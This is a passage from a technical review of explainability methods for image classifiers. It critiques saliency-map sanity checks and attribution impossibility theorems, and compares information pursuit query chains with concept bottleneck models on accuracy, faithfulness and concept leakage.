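Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. *Guided backpropagation*, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, did badly. Its maps barely changed in the first test, no matter how much of the network was random. In the second test they changed somewhat, but most of the digit still had positive scores.

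Integrated Gradients had mixed results. After several stages of randomisation, its map still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, stayed similar. With signs included, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline persists because each gradient is multiplied by xⱼ − x̄ⱼ. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore scores zero whatever the network has learned, and the other scores trace the shape of the object.

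### What a failed test means

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the results depend on the task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A map for a random network that responds to bright strokes might highlight it too. The two maps would then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the model.

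Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map must differ from that of an untrained network. In one, each picture combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The untrained network's maps highlighted both photographs, while the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, whether they were made with plain gradients or guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation can therefore respond to what a model has learned. But this evidence consists of example maps on artificial tasks. Because both methods pass, they also suspect that the test is too weak to show which is better.

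Another objection concerns the measurement. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, analysed SSIM, one of the similarity measures used in the tests. For two maps A and B, it contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps within a small window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have zero covariance and therefore a very low similarity, which counts as a good result. The test thus rewards noisy methods, and gradient maps are known to be noisy.

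Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should stay partly the same when only some of a network's layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can use the lake, whether its weights are learned or random. In their experiment with the VGG-16 network, the lake and the grass scored low both before and after they randomised the upper layers. This argument covers only partly random networks, so it doesn't explain why guided backpropagation's maps also stayed the same once every layer was random. The point about single-object pictures is a better reply to that result.

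The ranking of methods reverses under a different test. Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions of each picture and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. This test also has a weakness, since a partly blurred photograph is unlike any image the classifier was trained on.

Both replies accept that a useful explanation must depend on the model, but they dispute whether similar maps before and after randomisation prove that an explanation doesn't. Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a 2024 technical review, repeats the original verdict on guided backpropagation, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch. That classifier's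 maps changed a great deal after randomisation, and the paper concludes that they show what the model really uses. If the argument about noise is right, the change alone doesn't support that conclusion.

### Impossibility results

Bilodeau and colleagues raise a more general problem with methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A positive score from these methods does not reliably mean that brightening the pixel would raise the output, and a zero does not reliably mean that the pixel makes no difference, although people often read the scores this way.

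For example, suppose an image has a single pixel with value 0.8, and the baseline is 0. Two models both output 0.1 at the baseline and 0.6 at 0.8, but around 0.8 the first model's output rises with brightness and the second's falls. By completeness, the pixel's score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 in both models, so a user can't tell from the score whether slightly brightening the pixel would raise or lower the output.

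The theorem extends this to models with many features. A user wants to decide between two ways the model might behave near the current picture, such as rising or falling with a feature, and has only the feature's score to go on. *Specificity* is the probability of a correct verdict that the user can guarantee when the first behaviour is the true one, and *sensitivity* is the same for the second. For any complete and linear method,

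specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so the user can't guarantee anything better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the feature has room to vary around its current value, with at least part of the baseline lying outside that range. It also assumes that the model class is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the picture with a wide choice of behaviours further away, as ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are. One can then adjust the model near the baseline until the score takes any desired value, without changing the model near the picture.

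The theorem may not count against saliency maps in practice, because it covers every function a network could represent, and training on real pictures may produce only well-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't rule this out, so they tested it. They trained ten networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, chose random pixels in 20 test pictures, and raised and lowered each pixel's value by as much as 10% of its range. They then checked whether the scores predicted which way the output would change and which pixels it was most sensitive to. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance, but so did plain gradients and two other simple methods.

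The result on gradients doesn't follow from the theorem, because a gradient is correct by definition for a small enough change. Gradients failed in the experiment because the changes were larger. The experiment also tested single pixels, whereas people usually look at whole regions of a heat map. The theorem has a version for groups of features, but the image experiments didn't test groups. The theorem also doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, whose scores don't generally add up to the difference in output.

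As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding what one wants to know and then running the model many times. For example, one can vary the pixels in a ten-pixel watermark to see whether they affect the output. They calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a 1% effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly.

A newer theorem, proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), shows that no ranking of features that carry nearly the same information can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two equally accurate models rely on different members of a redundant pair. A ranking that is faithful to each model must change from one to the other, so it can be stable only if it leaves the pair unranked, which makes it incomplete. The paper's examples are statistical models such as random forests, but neighbouring pixels are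 often redundant too, so the problem probably also affects saliency maps. It may affect information pursuit as well. If two questions are almost equally informative, different training runs may favour different questions, and the chains will differ even though the resulting programs are equally accurate.

### A map and a chain for the same digit

In the chain for a handwritten 6 described earlier, the probability moved from the digit 1 to a group of four digits and then to 6. The four patches it used cover at most 36 of the picture's 784 pixels. A saliency map would give all 784 pixels a score for the class "6", with no order among them. Comparing it with a second map for the class "1" would not show when the 1 became unlikely or which evidence ruled it out.

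A saliency map doesn't show an order, but this is a smaller fault than it may seem. A black-box model receives all the pixels at once, so it has no sequence of questions for a map to show. The order in a chain comes from information pursuit and doesn't describe how some other classifier recognises a 6.

### The direct comparison of 2022

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested whether the top-scoring parts of a map identify the class as well as a chain of the same length. They used black-and-white versions of MNIST, KMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and treated each picture as follows:

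1. Count the 3 × 3 patches that information pursuit used for the picture.
2. Compute a saliency map for the class that a black-box model predicts.
3. Score each patch by the average score of its nine pixels and select the highest. Set the scores of its pixels to zero, then repeat until there are as many patches as in step 1.
4. Give the selected pixels to a variational autoencoder, a generative model of pictures and classes, and check whether the class it considers most probable is correct.

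The researchers ran Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP twice, once with signed scores and once with absolute values. The last row of the table shows the generative model's accuracy when it receives every patch.

| | MNIST | KMNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information pursuit | 96.78% | 91.02% | 85.60% |
| DeepSHAP | 87.98% | 88.90% | 88.36% |
| DeepSHAP, absolute values | 84.80% | 84.56% | 84.35% |
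| Integrated Gradients | 78.48% | 84.87% | 78.49% |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 70.39% | 84.72% | 64.95% |
| All patches | 99.05% | 94.25% | 87.56% |

Information pursuit wins clearly on MNIST and narrowly on KMNIST, while DeepSHAP wins on Fashion-MNIST. The MNIST result is a reason not to treat the most highlighted parts of a saliency map as a full justification, because even with DeepSHAP, those parts failed to identify the digit in about one picture in eight.

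However, the comparison measures sufficiency, which favours information pursuit because the method is designed to achieve it with as few patches as possible. A saliency map is meant to show how much each pixel contributed to a particular model's output. If three neighbouring patches along one stroke all contributed, a correct map should score all three highly, although the second and third add little to the first. Information pursuit would skip those two and select patches elsewhere. This redundancy should hurt saliency maps most when few patches are allowed, and the gap is indeed widest on MNIST, where chains average 5.2 patches, compared with 12.9 on KMNIST and 14.5 on Fashion-MNIST.

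The comparison also scores the selected patches with a variational autoencoder, the same kind of model that guides information pursuit. Information pursuit selects the patches that should make its own autoencoder's posterior most certain. If this kind of model handles some patterns badly, information pursuit can avoid them, but the saliency methods can't. Scoring with a separate network trained to classify partly hidden pictures would have been more neutral.

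The choice of baseline, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't report, may also matter. With the usual black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, so an empty patch can't outrank one with a positive score. Yet empty patches can be strong evidence, like the gap between the trouser legs in the earlier example. In one MNIST chain, an empty patch was the first sign that the digit might be a 5 and not a 0. A black baseline could therefore explain part of Integrated Gradients' poor results.

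Finally, the pictures are tiny and have only black and white pixels. The result may not hold for colour photographs, where people use saliency maps more often and 3 × 3 patches would be too small to show much.

### Why DeepSHAP did better than all the patches together

On Fashion-MNIST, a generative model reached 88.36% accuracy with the patches DeepSHAP chose, while the same kind of model reached only 87.56% with every patch. This is odd, because part of a picture can't contain more information about the class than the whole picture.

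A likely explanation is that the selection itself carries information, though Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't test this. The black-box model first classifies the whole picture, and DeepSHAP then picks the patches that most support the predicted class. Suppose an ambiguous garment has six independent patches, three favouring a shirt by two to one and three favouring a pullover by two to one. Together they leave the odds even. If the black-box model predicts a shirt, the map puts the three shirt patches first, and a judge given only those calculates odds of eight to one, or 89%, for a shirt. The judge then largely repeats the black-box model's prediction. A convolutional network that received all the patches was right 88.43% of the time, almost the same as DeepSHAP's figure.

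The results for absolute values fit this explanation. Ignoring the signs includes patches that count against the predicted class, and DeepSHAP's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST then drops to 84.35%. Information pursuit chooses each patch using only the patches already revealed, so it can't choose patches to support a prediction made from the whole image.

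## The case for concept-based explanations and how they compare

A saliency map can mark a bird's head as important without showing whether its colour, shape or texture mattered. Concept-based explanations name the property that mattered. Some methods test how sensitive a trained classifier is to a concept, while others build the classifier so that it bases every prediction on a list of concepts.

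### Testing a finished classifier for a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. The user defines a concept by collecting pictures of it, and some of their experiments used only 30. To test whether stripes matter when a classifier recognises zebras, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run pictures of striped things and random pictures through the classifier, and record the outputs of the units in one layer.
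2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of outputs. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector v.
3. For each zebra picture x, compute how fast the zebra score h rises when the layer's outputs f(x) move slightly in that direction: S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.
4. Report the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. This is the TCAV score.

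For example, if a layer has two units, the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S(x) = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. This is positive, so the picture counts towards the score. The calculation is the same as for a gradient saliency map, except that a direction meaning "more striped" replaces the single pixel.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used networks, they found that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The dogsled result may point to a fault, since a network that relies on huskies could fail to recognize a dogsled pictured without dogs.

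TCAV works on any trained network without changing it, and the user can test a concept that nobody considered during training. But the score counts only the sign of S(x), so a class in which every picture is only very slightly sensitive to stripes still gets a perfect 1. The score also describes a whole class. Kim and colleagues regard this as an advantage over saliency maps, which a user must inspect picture by picture, but a class-wide score doesn't explain why the classifier labeled a particular picture a zebra.

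The network may also not represent the concept clearly anywhere. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained linear classifiers to predict bird attributes from the activations of an ordinary species classifier, and 9.3% of the predictions were wrong. Networks trained to predict the same attributes got 3.1% to 3.4% wrong.

### Predicting the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first computes a value for every concept on a list, ĉ = g(x), and then predicts the class from those values alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). The function f is usually a linear layer, which gives class k the score

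s_k = b_k + Σ w_kj ĉ_j

Here w_kj is the weight of concept j for class k, and b_k is a constant. The product w_kj ĉ_j is the contribution of concept j, and these contributions are the explanation.

The idea is older than deep learning, but networks that predict classes directly from pixels displaced the early versions. Koh and colleagues revived it by resizing one layer of an existing network to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty for wrong concept values to the training loss. They compared three ways of training g and f. *Independent* training fits f to the true concept labels, *sequential* training fits it to the values that g predicts, and *joint* training adjusts both together. They tested all three on birds, with 112 attributes, and on knee X-rays, with ten clinical findings such as bone spurs.

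| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes | Typical error in arthritis grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3%, read out afterwards | 0.441 |

With joint training, the bottleneck lowers accuracy by 2.4 points on birds and does not lower it on knees. Generative information pursuit reached 76.7% on birds in 2022, which is between the independent and joint models, though the attribute lists and networks were different. With 112 attributes, an attribute error of 3.4% means nearly four wrong values per photograph. Koh and colleagues had cleaned the bird labels by majority vote within each species, which has the drawback described earlier.

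### Concepts from language models and CLIP

CBMs need labelled concepts, and labelling is as expensive for them as for information pursuit. Researchers got around this problem in much the same way. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares several CBMs that use CLIP to relate phrases to pictures.

The *post-hoc CBM* takes its concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as what an object has or is made of. A concept's value is the projection of CLIP's image vector onto the vector for the concept's phrase. A hybrid version adds a second linear layer that uses the image vector directly to correct the errors of the first. With 175 concepts, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.4% to 87.6%, but the concepts no longer account for the whole prediction.

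Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues developed the *label-free CBM*, and their GPT-3 concept lists also supplied the queries for Concept-QA. The method can use any image network and trains a concept layer to agree with CLIP's scores. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that lists from GPT-3 gave 0.1 to 1.5 points more accuracy than lists from ConceptNet on most datasets. The ConceptNet version failed completely on birds because ConceptNet has no information on names as specific as the Groove-billed Ani.

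*LaBo* also has a language model propose concepts, then selects a fixed number for each class. Shang and colleagues object that such lists grow with the number of classes and contain long descriptions that apply to only one class. For example, "Small, black insect with six legs" could be built from shorter concepts that other classes share. They note that about log₂ n yes/no concepts are enough in theory to tell n classes apart, the same minimum as in twenty questions.

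Their own *residual CBM* starts with a list of simple words and adds a few free vectors, trained to supply whatever the list lacks. It then replaces these vectors one at a time with concepts from a larger list, using a penalty that pulls each new vector towards existing words. In their examples, "nectar" helped to separate honeybees from dragonflies, and "rough" separated hawthorns from peaches. Kolek and colleagues address the same problem with learned queries, but they adjust the whole list instead of adding to it.

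### One photograph, explained both ways

A CBM shows all its evidence at once and gives each piece a number. Suppose one uses the three earlier questions about animals as its concepts and has learned these (invented) weights, with no constants:

| Concept | Zebra | Tiger | Bison | Dolphin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | +3 | +3 | −3 | −3 |
| Four legs | +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Hooves | +3 | −3 | +3 | −3 |

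For a photograph of a zebra with visible hooves, all three concepts have the value 1, so each concept's contribution equals its weight. The totals are 7, 1, 1 and −9, which a softmax converts to a 99.5% probability of zebra. A reader can see that the stripes count against a bison, the hooves count against a tiger, and the legs don't distinguish the zebra from either.

A concept's contribution to a single class's score can mislead, because only the differences between classes affect the prediction. Adding 5 to every class's weight for "four legs" would leave all the probabilities unchanged, but the legs would then contribute +6 to the zebra's score, twice as much as the stripes. Training usually penalises large weights, which limits such shifts but doesn't make a single contribution meaningful by itself.

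With the answer probabilities from the earlier example, information pursuit explains the same photograph as follows:

| Step | Zebra | Tiger | Bison | Dolphin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Stripes? Yes | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Hooves? Yes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The chain omits the legs because they would add nothing. It also shows which animals were still possible when the program asked about hooves, and therefore why it asked. But the change at each step isn't a contribution in the CBM's sense, because it depends on the order of the questions. The stripes raise the probability of a zebra by 25 points and the hooves by 50, but if the program had asked about hooves first, they would have raised it by 25 and the stripes by 50.

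The chain also ends once the program is confident, so it can miss evidence against its conclusion. If the answer to "four legs?" had been no, something would be wrong with either the picture or the answers. The CBM would list that value, but the chain would end before asking the question. A full list of three concepts is easy to read, but CBMs use hundreds for CIFAR-100, which may be more than a person can take in.

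### Correcting a wrong answer

Koh and colleagues designed their models so that people could correct the predicted concepts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact in the X-ray, she can change the value of that concept, and the model recomputes the arthritis grade. In simulations, such corrections raised accuracy well above that of an ordinary network. A network that predicts concepts and class side by side doesn't allow this, because changing a concept has no effect on the class.

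A correction changes a value inside the model and does not imply that the concept causes the outcome. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. Correcting a wrong value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade.

Suppose the concept network misses the zebra's stripes. In the CBM, the totals become 4 for the zebra, −2 for the tiger, 4 for the bison and −6 for the dolphin, so zebra and bison tie at just under 50%. Changing the value for stripes from 0 to 1, while leaving the other two concept values unchanged, restores the zebra to 99.5%.

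A chain can be corrected too, but correcting one answer can also change the questions that follow. After "stripes: no", only the bison and the dolphin remain, so the program asks "four legs?", gets a yes and predicts a bison. It is fully confident because the invented probabilities allow for no mistakes about stripes. If a person changes the first answer to yes, the zebra and the tiger remain instead. Both have four legs, so the program asks about hooves next.

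The person could also keep "four legs: yes" and change only the answer about stripes. V-IP's predictor can handle this because it trains on arbitrary histories as well as its own chains. It would put the zebra and the tiger at 50% each, and the next question could be about hooves. This keeps the answers the person has already checked, but the chain then includes a question that information pursuit wouldn't have chosen.

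An early mistake in a long chain can affect many later questions. For the shark picture mentioned earlier, Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that V-IP first established that the picture contained an animal with scaly skin. Concept-QA then wrongly answered that the animal did not live near water, and the questions about snakes followed. A person who corrected that answer and reran V-IP would probably have a largely new set of answers to check. V-IP also recovered without help when it eventually asked about a marine animal and got a yes, and after 13 questions it had narrowed the possibilities to three kinds of shark.

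In both methods, a true correction can also make the prediction worse. Suppose an answering model answers yes to "lives near water" for 20% of shark pictures and 40% of snake pictures. A predictor trained on its answers learns that a yes favours snakes over sharks by two to one. If a person then corrects the answer for a shark picture from no to yes, the predicted probability of a shark falls. Independent training avoids this problem because it fits the final layer to true labels. Sequential training and V-IP with Concept-QA don't avoid it, because both train the predictor on a model's answers. Koh and colleagues found that the ways of training differ in how they trade accuracy without corrections against accuracy with them.

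### Static and sequential explanations

Chattopadhyay and colleagues and Kolek and colleagues consider the order of the questions to be the main difference between information pursuit and a concept bottleneck model (CBM). They describe a CBM's explanation as static because it reports every concept's contribution to the final prediction, whereas information pursuit shows the sequence of questions and how the posterior changes with each answer.

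Chattopadhyay, Sulam and Vidal's tutorial slides, *Foundations of Interpretable AI*, add three criticisms of CBMs. First, a linear layer can't express every relation between concepts and classes. Second, users don't always want weights as an explanation, especially if they aren't AI experts. Third, every image of a class gets the same explanation.

The point about linear layers is correct. For example, the earlier cards belong to the class "same" if their two halves match. Under any linear score, black-black and white-white have the same total as black-white and white-black. So no linear layer can put both matching cards above a threshold and both non-matching cards below it. V-IP's predictor is a non-linear network and can represent the rule.

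But a CBM doesn't have to be linear. Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network to grade the knee X-rays, which removes the limitation but also the simple list of contributions. A non-linear predictor doesn't solve the whole problem for information pursuit either, because the greedy rule may never ask about the two halves.

The claim that all pictures of a class get the same explanation applies only to the weights. The contributions also depend on the concept values, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues themselves explain in the Concept-QA paper. For example, hooves can contribute +3 to the zebra score in one picture and nothing in another where grass hides them.

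CBMs can also give shorter explanations. Shang and colleagues use a sparse final layer, in which many weights are zero, and display the five concepts with the highest values for each picture. The display is easy to read but isn't sufficient, because their model has 387 concepts on CIFAR-100, and the 382 that a reader doesn't see can still affect the prediction. In a query-answer chain, the predictor receives only the answers to questions that the program asked.

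*Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* closes this gap by setting every concept value below a threshold to zero before the linear layer. Only the remaining concepts reach the classifier, and they differ from picture to picture. In one example, "a flag" matched the picture but had little weight, while "designated fairways and greens" had a large weight. A reader can thus distinguish what is in the picture from what decided the class. A chain has no separate weight for each answer, although a posterior that barely changes after an answer hints that the answer mattered little.

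A CBM can use a sequence of questions adapted to the image, although most don't. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), a learned policy decides which attributes to request during prediction. Its chest X-ray data include findings that anyone can recognise and others that require a radiologist, so the choice of question also affects whether a radiologist is needed.

### Accuracy against four bottleneck models

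Kolek and colleagues compared V-IP using learned queries with four CBMs, whose results they took from Shang and colleagues. All the methods used the RN50 version of CLIP. The number of queries or concepts is in brackets. The last row is a linear classifier that Shang and colleagues trained on CLIP's image vectors, without concepts.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| V-IP, learned queries | 88.55% (128) | 68.02% (823) |
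| Residual CBM | 88.03% (247) | 67.91% (387) |
| LaBo | 87.52% (300) | 67.36% (2,000) |
| Label-free CBM | 86.77% (143) | 67.45% (892) |
| Post-hoc CBM | 82.08% (1,058) | 54.50% (1,175) |
| No concepts | 88.58% | 69.95% |

For the post-hoc CBM on CIFAR-100, Kolek and colleagues print 56.00%, but the best result in Shang and colleagues' table is 54.50%.

V-IP is more accurate than the residual CBM by 0.52 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.11 on CIFAR-100, or 52 and 11 of the 10,000 test pictures in each dataset. Neither paper reports how much these figures vary between training runs, and differences this small could easily come from chance. Kolek and colleagues claim only that their method is competitive.

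The table also provides very little evidence about short chains. The earlier query sets for these datasets contained 128 and 824 queries, and Kolek and colleagues state that they matched those sizes. V-IP therefore asked every question on CIFAR-10, and all or all but one on CIFAR-100. When V-IP asks every question, the order has no effect on the final prediction, so neither does the querier. The comparison is between a small non-linear network and a linear layer, each of which receives practically all the scores on its own list.

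The answers were also CLIP's scores instead of yes or no. Kolek and colleagues chose scores to match the CBM experiments, but in the same paper they call yes/no answers essential for interpretability and scores difficult to interpret. In the test of learned queries described earlier, switching to yes/no answers lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about seven points, a far larger difference than the lead over the residual CBM.

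Shang and colleagues explain why using scores helps accuracy so much. If a model has at least as many independent concepts as the image vector has entries, a linear layer can reconstruct the whole vector from the scores, and the concepts no longer restrict what the classifier receives. RN50's vectors have 1,024 entries, and 823 scores can preserve much of their content. Concept leakage, in which scores carry information that the concepts' names don't suggest, is a possible problem for both methods.

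The version of CLIP makes a larger difference than the choice between a bottleneck and a chain. With a stronger version, Kolek and colleagues reached 95.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only ten yes/no questions, more than any method in the table reached with over a hundred scores. In the 2024 Concept-QA experiments, chains of yes/no answers averaged 5.5 questions on CIFAR-10 and 21.3 on CIFAR-100. Comparing these chains with CBMs would require giving both methods yes/no answers from the same model and the same number of concepts per picture.

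*Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement*, from another group, comes closer to controlling for explanation length. The researchers gave the same GPT-3 concepts to three methods: a label-free CBM, the geometric version of information pursuit that selects concepts by their angles, and their own refinement method. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and birds, they also set the geometric version to use as many concepts per picture as their own method, which averaged 11, 20 and 28 respectively. They couldn't adjust the length of the label-free CBM's explanations.

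The refinement method was the most accurate on four of the five datasets. It lets training move each concept's vector by up to 0.1, an angle of less than six degrees, to make up for inaccuracies in CLIP. The concept keeps its name, so a larger movement would make it less certain that the name still fits. On ImageNet, the method took about 2 hours, compared with about 33 for the geometric version. Because all three methods use scores, this 2025 result doesn't show how yes/no chains compare with CBMs either.

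The exception was the bird dataset, where the label-free CBM did best. Its image network had been trained on birds, whereas the other two methods used CLIP's general-purpose vectors. Shang and colleagues also found birds difficult. Using the same CLIP vectors, a linear classifier without concepts identified 72.1% of the birds, a CBM with human-labelled attributes 65.1% and the residual CBM 62.4%. The researchers suggest that common words don't capture the small differences between similar species, and propose a specialised list of concepts for such tasks.

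## Whether the chain gives the real reasons for the prediction

A short, readable explanation can still be wrong about why a model made its prediction. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what the model actually used. They have to run experiments to find out whether a saliency map is faithful, and the dispute over the randomisation tests shows how hard such experiments are to interpret. Proponents of information pursuit claim that a query-answer chain is faithful because of how the program is built.

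### The argument from construction

The predictor receives only the history, so nothing else can have influenced the prediction. Two pictures that produce the same history get the same prediction, however different they look. Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded from this in 2023 that the questions and answers "provide a complete explanation for the prediction". In the Concept-QA paper, Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the same argument to call the chain faithful.

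Unlike sufficiency in the earlier optimisation problem, this claim doesn't depend on the quality of the query set. If the set contains only useless questions, the program will predict badly, but its chain will still contain everything the prediction was based on.

How much the argument covers depends on where the answers come from. When the queries are image patches, the program copies the pixels, so the chain records everything that passed from the picture to the predictor. When the queries are about wings or bellies, a neural network computes the answers from the picture, and the argument covers only what happens after that.

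### Why the choice of questions carries no hidden information

The predictor receives the program's questions as well as the answers, so the choice of questions could reveal the class. Suppose a program has access to a whole image of a handwritten digit and shows a predictor only one pixel. It could show the first pixel of the top row for a 0, the second for a 1, and so on. All these pixels are black, but a predictor trained alongside the program could learn to predict the digit perfectly from the pixel's position, and the "explanation" would be that one black pixel.

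Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that this can happen when one network selects features after seeing the whole input and a second network learns to predict from the selection. To detect it, they evaluate the selected features with a separate predictor trained on random subsets of features, so it had no chance to learn the code. The odd result for DeepSHAP on clothing pictures may be a milder case of the same problem.

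Information pursuit rules this out. The querier computes the next question from the history alone, so anyone who had the history and the querier could work out the question without seeing the picture. Learning which question comes next therefore adds nothing:

P(Y | h, next question) = P(Y | h)

The stopping rules also use only the history, so they are safe for the same reason. But the geometric version of information pursuit lacks this protection, because it compares every concept with the vector for the whole image.

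### How the predictor weighs the answers

The argument shows which answers the predictor received, but not why they led to one class instead of another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues show a chain for a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog, in which each query reveals a patch of 8 × 8 pixels. The first patch contained the snout, and most of the probability moved to "cat". They explain that the snout looks like the left side of a cat's face. Both animals remained plausible until a later patch showed the left ear, which raised the probability of "dog" above 99%.

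The remark about the cat's face is plausible, but it is the researchers' interpretation of the patch. The chain contains only the pixels and the probabilities before and after the patch is revealed, and a deep network computed those probabilities from the pixels. Predictors that work with verbal questions are also complex. In the ImageNet experiment with CLIP's scores, the querier and the predictor have 41.7 million weights in total.

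Other designs are easier to inspect at this step. In a linear concept bottleneck model, a reader can look up the weight of each concept. In generative information pursuit, Bayes' rule determines the effect of an answer from the probability the model assigns to that answer under each class.

With V-IP, one can test the predictor by deleting an answer from the chain and recomputing the probabilities. This is a fairer test than blurring part of a photograph, because V-IP trains its predictor on random sets of questions and answers, so a chain with a gap resembles its training inputs. A chain of 20 answers has about a million subsets, few enough to try them all. Such a test can show that the prediction depends on "bone spur: yes", but not why the network gives that answer so much weight.

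### What the answering model looked at

Concept-QA answers every question from the same CLIP vector for the whole picture, so the head, the background and a watermark in the corner can all affect the answer to "yellow belly?", not just the belly.

This matters most where an irrelevant clue is a good predictor. Suppose most scans from one hospital show an abnormally dilated brain region, and the answering model has learned to recognise the hospital's mark. It may answer "dilated: yes" because of the mark. The doctor reads a medically sound reason, and nothing in the chain shows that the prediction depended on the mark.

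Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that a chain is interpretable only to the extent that its answers are true. Their example is a model that answers yes to "stripes" for a picture with a checkerboard pattern and no stripes. They therefore compared Concept-QA's answers with people's, which gave the accuracy and F1 scores reported earlier.

Whether an answer is true and whether it rests on the right evidence are separate questions. The model that mistakes a checkerboard for stripes uses the right part of the picture but gets the answer wrong. A model that infers a yellow belly from the head gets the answer right from the wrong evidence, and comparing its answers with people's would count this as a success.

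### Concept leakage

Mutual information gives one way to measure concept leakage, the information in a concept's value that its name doesn't suggest. Let A be the true answer to a query and Â the answering model's output, which can be a score or a yes or no. The leakage is then

I(Y; Â | A)

the information that the output provides about the class Y once the true answer is known. It is zero if the output always equals the true answer. It is also zero if the mistakes are unrelated to the class. It is positive if the mistakes, or the fine differences between scores, follow the class.

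Scores leak information easily because they vary even when the true answer doesn't, as with the earlier questions about a mahout and a shaggy mane for a picture of a shark. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the mahout score is always below zero but exceeds −1 in 70% of great white pictures and 30% of tiger shark pictures. If the two species are equally likely at first, a yes/no answer with the threshold at zero gives no information about the species, but knowing whether the score exceeds −1 gives 0.119 bits. Two such independent scores, both above −1, raise the probability of a great white from 50% to 84%. That is enough to explain how two irrelevant questions took the real program's confidence above 80%. In another run with CLIP's scores, the program's final question was about shrimp, although the leading candidates after 11 queries were a bison, a bighorn sheep and an Arabian camel.

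The results for learned queries give a rough idea of how much leakage contributes to accuracy. When Kolek and colleagues replaced yes/no answers with scores, accuracy rose by between 0.8 and 7.3 points, depending on the dataset. Leakage may not account for the whole rise. A score can legitimately express that a wing is half hidden, and forcing it into a yes or no creates errors. The lists of queries may also have differed, because training adapts them to the kind of answer.

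Restricting answers to yes or no limits leakage to one bit per answer but doesn't prevent it. Suppose two equally likely species differ in the colour of their bellies and backs, and every photograph shows the bird from behind. The true answer to whether a yellow belly is visible is always no, so it carries no information about the species. If a model recognises the species from its back and answers as if it could see the belly, its answer carries one bit, all of it leakage. Telling 200 equally likely species apart takes 7.64 bits, so eight such answers could identify the species even if none of the attributes were visible.

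Giving every image in a class the same labels encourages this behaviour. After the majority vote on the bird labels, a network can get a perfect training score by recognising the species and outputting that species' list of attributes. If it does, it outputs "yellow belly: yes" because it has identified the bird, although the chain presents that answer as a reason for the identification.

Concept-QA's labels create a weaker version of the same incentive, because GPT decides whether a concept is irrelevant for a whole class at once. To learn to answer "no" for grass when a tiger is lying on it, the network has to recognise the tiger. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute V-IP's shorter chains with Concept-QA to better answers. This is probably part of the explanation, since the answers agreed with people's more often than thresholded CLIP scores did. But answers that encode the class would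 also shorten the chains, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### The shark that did not live near water

In the shark chain described earlier, V-IP recovered from Concept-QA's false answer about water and narrowed the possibilities to three kinds of shark. But the false answer stayed in the history, so the chain contained both "lives near water: no" and "marine animal: yes". No real animal fits both, but the predictor still worked because it was trained on Concept-QA's answers, including the mistakes. If Concept-QA often gives this pair of answers for sharks, the contradiction may even be good evidence for a shark.

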